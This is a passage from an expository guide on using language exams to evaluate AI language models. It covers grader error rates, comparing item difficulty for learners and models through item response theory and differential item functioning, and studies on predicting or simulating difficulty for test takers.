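Examples in the prompt can teach a model the expected format, but the results are mixed. When *Pass or Fail?* put five worked examples before each question, KriKri's score on closed questions in the university exams rose from 56.7% to 65.3%, but its score on short-answer questions in the school exams fell from 21.7% to 8.6%. Llama 3.1 8B answered one Latin grammar question in English, although the question and all the examples were in Greek.

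### Free answers and grader errors

Removing the answer options takes away the information they supply. Chandak and colleagues give the model only the question, then have a second model decide whether its free answer matches the key. On the maths problems, a matcher with just 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with exact checking (π = 0.97). DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when it had the key but only 0.72 when it had to judge the answers without it.

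Researchers repeated the test on two hard multiple-choice sets and had people grade 800 free answers. Recent matchers, which check free answers against a reference answer, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without answer options, accuracy on the graduate-level science set GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20%, and the best model scored 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the ranking, while some models with downloadable weights moved down.

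More than half of the questions were excluded before this comparison because they made sense only with their options or had several correct answers. A language exam would also lose items. "What does the text say about opening times?" works without options, but "Which is the best title?" has no single correct answer without them. Most grammar gap-fills should remain usable if they give the base form of the missing word, as many open gap-fills do.

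#### The grader's mistakes

Longer answers need more judgement from the grader. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses the written second stage of the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, with 395 questions in 919 parts. It leaves out the essays and replaces images with descriptions. The Brazilian model Sabiá-4 turned each official answer into a list of points and checked which of these a reply contained. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 21 models tested scored between 4.18 (Llama 3.2 11B) and 9.10 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On the questions about Portuguese, the range was about 4.5 to 9.3.

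Two people checked 200 of the grader's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 94.5%, and the grader agreed with one of them on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Most of the grader's errors were giving credit where the people didn't. The grader, Sabiá-4, was also one of the 21 models it graded, and it scored 8.60. Santos and colleagues found no sign that it favoured any family of models, but a check on five models and 11 question parts could easily miss a small bias. Grading cost about $83, nearly twice the $43 spent on having the models answer.

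Other graders are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, about the same rate as in the Brazilian study. But for 10.8% of all answers, the grader marked wrong what people accepted, and the reverse happened for only 0.9%. The tested model scored 72.0% by the human verdicts and 62.1% by the grader's.

The agreement rate therefore doesn't show which way the score has moved. Two error rates do. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, *m* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

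measured score = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

In the legal benchmark, *m* is 10.8/72.0, or 15%, and *f* is 0.9/28.0, or about 3%. With this grader, a model that deserves 80% would score 69% and one that deserves 60% would score 52%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 16. A model that knows nothing would score *f*, about 3%, compared with 25% by chance on four-option items. Solving the equation for *p* corrects the score, as long as the grader errs at the same rates for every model. This may not hold, because Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

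Incomplete keys also cause errors that a better grader can't fix. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that have only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, and averaging several graders doesn't help because they share the error. Gap-fill items have the same problem when the list of acceptable words is incomplete. Before the final marking, a speaker of the language should read the answers that several strong models gave but the key rejects, and add the valid ones to the list.

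Automatic marking can rank models correctly and still get their scores wrong. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 2026 problems of the International Linguistics Olympiad, which include gap-fill and matching tasks in languages the contestants have probably never seen. Members of the official jury graded five of the systems by the same rules they used for the human contestants. The automatic scores, which combined exact matches with overlapping letter sequences, ranked the five in the same order as the jury did. But they were too low for the strong systems and about 13 points too high for the weak ones.

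## Checking whether the level holds for a model

A model that gets 85% of a B2 reading section right may know the language less well than a person with the same score, even if the items can't be answered without their passages, the options contain no cues and the marking is sound. Testers set the level by how hard the items are for learners, and some things that make a text hard for learners matter little to a model.

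### Why reading can be easier than its level

| Source of difficulty | Learner | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Has met few of them | Has met many more in training, and can often work out others from a related language |
| Long text | Forgets earlier paragraphs and has to reread | Has the whole text available at every step, though small models still have trouble with long ones |
| Time limit | Has to skim, or skip items | Has none |
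| Grammar and spelling rules peculiar to the language | Studies them in class | Has to pick them up from whatever texts in that language its training data contained |

The Luxembourgish item about skating on frozen ponds shows the difference. Anyone who reads German will recognise *Wanter* (German *Winter*) and *Schlittschong* (German *Schlittschuh*, an ice skate) and can guess that people are skating on something in winter. That would be enough for a reading item about what people do there, but this grammar item requires the rule for dropping a final *n*, which standard German doesn't have. A model trained on a lot of German and little Luxembourgish is in the same position as the German reader.

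Scores on language exams often fit this explanation. At B2, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 81% of the Luxembourgish reading items right and 67% of the grammar items, and GPT-4 did better on the Spanish reading items than on those about word formation and meaning. Guessing accounts for some of the Luxembourgish gap, because many of the comprehension items are true/false. If guessing alone would score 40% on reading and 25% on grammar, correcting for it shrinks the gap from 14 points to about 12. If all the B2 reading items were true/false, the corrected gap would be only 6 points. The reading items may also have been easier for learners, but nobody can tell that from the model's scores.

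### A test on Basque

Basque has no known relatives, although it shares many words with Spanish and French. If reading depends largely on general ability and grammar depends largely on exposure to the language, a strong general model should do relatively well on Basque reading, and a weaker model with a lot of Basque training should do relatively well on grammar and vocabulary.

Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024), in *Latxa*, provide a comparison of this kind. They took Meta's Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English, and continued its training on about 4.2 billion tokens of Basque. They then tested the result, Latxa, on past papers from 1998 to 2008 for EGA, the official C1 certificate in Basque. One set has 5,169 short items, mostly on points such as grammar, vocabulary and spelling, with an average length of 50 characters. The other has 352 reading items from the same exams, with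 texts of about 5,300 characters. These are the scores in per cent, before and after correction for guessing:

| Model | Short items | Corrected | Reading items | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24.2 | −1 | 27.8 | 3 |
| Latxa 13B | 44.1 | 25 | 32.7 | 9 |
| Latxa 70B | 60.7 | 48 | 50.6 | 33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7 | 42 | 75.9 | 67 |

The two best models rank in opposite orders on the reading items and the short items, although both sets come from C1 exams. GPT-4 Turbo scored 19 points higher on reading than on the short items, while Latxa 70B scored 10 points lower. If the reading items were simply easier, Latxa should have scored higher on them too. Whether reading items are easier than their level suggests therefore depends on the model as well as the exam.

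Latxa's low reading score, however, may be due to the length of the prompt and not to misunderstanding the text. Each short item came after five worked examples, but each reading item came after only one, because more would not have fitted. Basque words take up about 3.4 tokens each in Latxa's training data, so a prompt with two long texts probably came close to the 4,096 tokens of its training sequences, or went over.

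GPT-4 Turbo's gap between the two sets is harder to dismiss, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. Although Etxaniz and colleagues found no sign of the test items in Latxa's training data, they could not check GPT-4 Turbo's. They also had no results from the people who sat the exams, so the reading items may have been easier for people too. Both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models know Basque.

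### Plainer wording in finance exams

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 1,560 multiple-choice questions from mock papers for the three-level Chartered Financial Analyst exams. They calculated each question's Flesch Reading Ease, a score that is higher for text with shorter sentences and words. The median score was almost the same for questions the models got right and those they got wrong, so Yao and colleagues concluded that plainer passages were no easier for the models.

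OpenAI's o1 scored lower as the exam level rose, with 94.8% at Level I, 89.3% at Level II and 79.1% at Level III. When Yao and colleagues added extracts from the official curriculum to the prompt, o1 still got 38 Level II questions wrong, and they traced 30 of those errors to missing or mistaken knowledge of finance. Not knowing the rules peculiar to one language may cause similar errors in a language exam, since a model can't work out those rules from the text it is given.

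The finance result is only a rough guide to language exams. A comparison of medians can miss a modest effect, and the questions at Levels II and III varied little in readability. They were also in English, the language the models handle best. In Luxembourgish, the five strongest models together got 82% of the reading items right at B2, 77% at C1 and 69% at C2, so at least some of what makes a text advanced affects models too.

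### Comparing item difficulty for learners and models

A direct check needs results from learners and from the model on the same items. The evaluator would proceed like this:

1. Obtain each item's facility value (the share of learners who got it right) from the exam board, along with a description of the learners.
2. Run the model on each item with the key in every position, and record how often it is right or the average probability it gives to the key.
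3. Correlate the two sets of figures, separately for each level.
4. Fit an item response model, which puts test takers and items on one scale.
5. Test for differential item functioning, which means that an item is easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability.

The correlation, r, is 1 if the model's results rise exactly in line with the learners' and 0 if the two are unrelated. The levels need separate correlations because different people sit them. An item that 70% of C2 candidates get right is probably much harder than one that 60% of B1 candidates get right, so pooling the facility values across levels would mix the difficulty of the items with the ability of the candidates. Small sections are also a problem, because with 26 items a correlation below about 0.39 is hard to tell from chance.

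#### The item response model

The Rasch model gives the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's difficulty alone. A version for multiple-choice items adds two more features of the item:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the test taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the chance that a very weak test taker gets the item right. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula becomes the Rasch model.

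On an item with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.25, a person with an ability of 0.5 has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 31% at an ability of −1.5 and 94% at 2.5.

If the exam board supplies *a*, *b* and *c* for every item, the evaluator only has to estimate the model's ability, and can do so separately for each section. Suppose an exam has 26 grammar and 26 reading items, all with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, and a model gets 13 grammar items and 21 reading items right. Solving the formula for *θ* gives −0.7 for grammar and 1.1 for reading. If the board puts the border between B1 and B2 at 0, the model is at B1 in grammar and B2 in reading. Its combined ability of about 0.2 is not an accurate estimate for either section.

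If both sections measured the same ability, a gap this wide would still arise by chance about one time in fifty with 26 items in each. Some learners also have uneven results. German speakers who learn Luxembourgish, for example, probably read it far better than they write it. A board that records candidates' first languages could check whether the model's results resemble theirs.

#### A worked example

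Testing single items for differential functioning requires a group of models, since one model is only one test taker. Suppose that 400 learners and 20 models have answered eight B2 items, four on reading and four on grammar. To compare the groups on the scale of the Rasch model, the evaluator converts each share *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracts the learners' figure from the models':

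| Item | Learners correct | Models correct | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 80% | 95% | 1.56 |
| Reading 2 | 65% | 90% | 1.58 |
| Reading 3 | 50% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Reading 4 | 40% | 80% | 1.79 |
| Grammar 1 | 80% | 75% | −0.29 |
| Grammar 2 | 65% | 60% | −0.21 |
| Grammar 3 | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| Grammar 4 | 40% | 35% | −0.21 |

Within each section, the items that are hard for learners also tend to be hard for the models. The correlation between learners and models is 0.89 for the reading items and 0.99 for the grammar items. It falls to 0.48 over all eight items because the reading section as a whole is easier for the models.

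The grammar items can serve as anchors, which the evaluator assumes work the same way in both groups. Their average difference is −0.28. Relative to that average, the reading items are about two units easier for the models, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 88%.

With the reading items as anchors, the same data would make the grammar items two units harder for the models. The calculation shows that the sections differ, but not which one gives the model's true level. It would also miss a change that affected every item equally. If all eight items were two units easier for the models, the calculation would give the models higher ability estimates.

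A full test compares learners and models that have the same total score, or estimates ability and difficulty together. It also needs many more than 20 models, because with 20, each model changes a share in the table by 5 percentage points. Models share much of their training data, so 20 of them provide less independent evidence than 20 people.

### Whether models find the same items hard

The best evidence comes from English reading items that Cambridge English has released for research, many of them with learners' results. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used 504 of these items, from B1 to C2, and 549 questions from American school tests in reading, history and economics. They ran 18 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on each item with the answer options in four different orders, and averaged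 the probability each model gave to the correct answer across those orders.

Large models were nearly always too confident, so Säuberli and colleagues spread out each model's probabilities until they matched the learners' answers as closely as possible. They made this adjustment on the same items they used for the comparison, so their results are a best case. Correlations with facility values were highest on the 115 B1 reading items, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. This means that the learners' results account for about 10% to 31% of the variation in a model's results. Neither the size of a model nor its developer made a clear difference.

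The models also did not make the same mistakes as people. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a baseline that treats all distractors in an item as equally tempting. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only at B1. A distractor that catches many learners may therefore not mislead a model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model to their right and wrong answers on 793 Cambridge questions. The resulting difficulties had a correlation of 0.31 with those for learners.

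Almost all the mismatches were items that were hard for learners but easy for models. Among the third of items that learners found hardest, 22% (about 58 items) were each solved by more than 90% of the models. Among the third that learners found easiest, only about one item was answered incorrectly by most of the models. This supports the idea that a reading section's level overstates how hard it is for models, but the Cambridge items are all reading items, so they can't show whether the same is true of grammar.

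Strong models make few errors to compare across levels. GPT-5 answered 95.8% of the 793 Cambridge questions correctly, making about 33 errors. A few faulty answer keys among those 33 would noticeably change any correlation, and stronger models make even fewer errors. An evaluator can use smaller models, but the result then describes those models. Another option is to record the strong model's probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, but the result then describes its confidence.

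#### Evidence from national exams

Data on native speakers are also available in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026), which turns Japan's 2022 national test for Grade 9 into a benchmark with the answers of 928,509 pupils. For each item, the benchmark lists the share of pupils who gave each type of right or wrong answer, so an evaluator can check whether a model makes the same mistakes as pupils.

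Pupils averaged 69.3% on the Japanese-language items, 52.0% on maths and 49.7% on science. On the multiple-choice items, GPT-5 got four of five right in Japanese, three of four in maths and ten of eleven in science. It did best in science, where pupils scored lowest, although the pupils' averages also include open questions.

With only nine Japanese-language items, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance. The test measures how well pupils know their first language, so its results don't apply directly to an exam for foreign learners.

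*GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of China's college entrance exam, found that models' scores hardly followed question difficulty. The Rasch curve was less accurate than predicting the average score for every question. However, the difficulty ratings came from human annotators and language models, not from candidates' results, and rating errors would also worsen the fit.

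#### The same items in several languages

An item's difficulty for models also depends on its language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about 100 models of under 20 billion parameters on translated versions of two tests, one of school maths and one of general knowledge. They fitted item response models separately for each language. The correlation between item difficulties in different languages averaged about 0.5 on both tests. On the maths test, it was 0.67 between English and Spanish and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

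They then tested for differential item functioning against English, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. The figures below are averages over the other languages:

| Test | Items that work differently from the English version | Average shift in difficulty, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 48.3% | 1.14 |
| General knowledge | 31.8% | 1.50 |

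In Swahili, 69% of the general-knowledge items worked differently. These differences remain after adjusting for some languages being harder for the models overall, so they are specific to particular items. They could be caused by a bad translation or by a word that is common in one language and rare in another. Learners' results from an English exam are therefore a poor guide to how hard a translated version will be for a model, even if the translation is careful.

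The study is a useful guide to method, although neither test is a language exam and the comparison is between languages rather than between people and models. Difficulty was much more stable across languages than discrimination, so an evaluator with a modest number of models should start with the Rasch model and add discrimination and guessing only if there is enough data to estimate them.

### Predicting difficulty for people

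Without learners' results, an evaluator might be tempted to ask a model how hard each item would be for people. This is a different skill from answering the item. Li and colleagues tested both on the Cambridge questions. To test prediction, they gave the model the question and its key, and asked for a difficulty rating:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correlation of its ratings with difficulty for learners |
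|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 0.36 |

GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 but was worse at predicting which ones learners would find hard. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, averaged over the Cambridge questions and three other exams, was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for GPT-5. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, meaning that a model that answers every question easily can't predict which ones others find hard.

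The way researchers ask for ratings may matter as much as the model's ability. Li and colleagues had models rate questions with no role and in the roles of a weak, an average and a strong student. Averaging these ratings raised the correlation on the Cambridge questions to 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for GPT-4.1. The roles hardly affected the models' answers, and GPT-5 still got 95.7% right when told to answer as a weak student.

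In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from an American college admission test as easy, medium or hard. Some models underestimated the difficulty. Of the 217 test questions, 65 were hard for students. GPT-4.1 labelled 28 of these as hard, GPT-5.4 three and GPT-5 none. GPT-5 also called 89% of the medium questions easy.

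GPT-5 was also worse than GPT-4.1 at ordering the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.60. Its more obvious fault was that it set the labels too low, which learners' results on a few dozen items might partly correct. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on 1,010 labelled questions, predicted the labels better than any of the large models did without such training. This study and the one by Li and colleagues share three researchers and most of their admission-test questions, so they count as one body of evidence on GPT-5's weakness.

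#### Simulating a whole group of candidates

The exam provider LanguageCert tried simulating candidates with a model instead. In *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026) used a 30-item English reading test that 671 people had taken. They had GPT-4 answer each item many times, posing as test takers at given CEFR levels.

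In the simplest version, the imaginary A1 candidates got 4.8% right. Blind guessing would have given about 24%, so GPT-4 was mostly avoiding the right answer rather than imitating a beginner who guesses.

In the most detailed version, GPT-4 simulated 671 candidates with the same mix of levels as the real ones, and had a syllabus describing what people at each level know. The simulated candidates averaged 55.4% and the real ones 56.8%, but the results on single items were not close. GPT-4 predicted that 84% of candidates would get item 6 right, and 38% did. It predicted 34% for item 27, and 79% got it right.

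The predictions missed the true facility values by 15 percentage points on average. Predicting 55% for every item would have missed by only 13. The correlation between predicted and real values was 0.45, but nearly all of that came from differences between the five parts of the test. GPT-4's average prediction fell with each part, from 85% in the first to 34% in the last, but real candidates found the third part hardest. Within the parts, the correlation was 0.06, so the predictions contained almost no information about which items in a part were hard.

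A simulated average that matches the real one is therefore not evidence that the items behave as they do for people. Coniam and colleagues also concluded that the method is too unreliable for decisions about single items.

### Getting the learners' results

The main obstacle to these checks is that exam boards rarely publish item statistics. Säuberli and colleagues explain that boards usually keep the items of important exams confidential so that future candidates can't see them, and seldom release individual test takers' answers. Even the Cambridge data include learners' answers for only some of the questions, and the documentation doesn't explain exactly how Cambridge rescaled the difficulty values, so Säuberli and colleagues could not reconstruct the curve for each item.

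A board can do the comparison without publishing anything. The evaluator sends it the model's result on each item, and the board returns the correlation for each section and a list of the items that work differently for the model. For the Luxembourgish exams, the evaluator would ask the Institut National des Langues Luxembourg. The evaluator could also use retired papers, since a board has less reason to protect the statistics of items it will not use again, but the model may have seen those papers in training.

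If the board refuses, the evaluator can run a trial. With 100 learners, a facility value near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but not to rank items of similar difficulty. The learners have to be near the exam's level, because beginners would fail nearly every item in a C1 section and advanced speakers would fail hardly any. For a small language such as Luxembourgish, finding 100 learners at C1 may well be harder than running the models.
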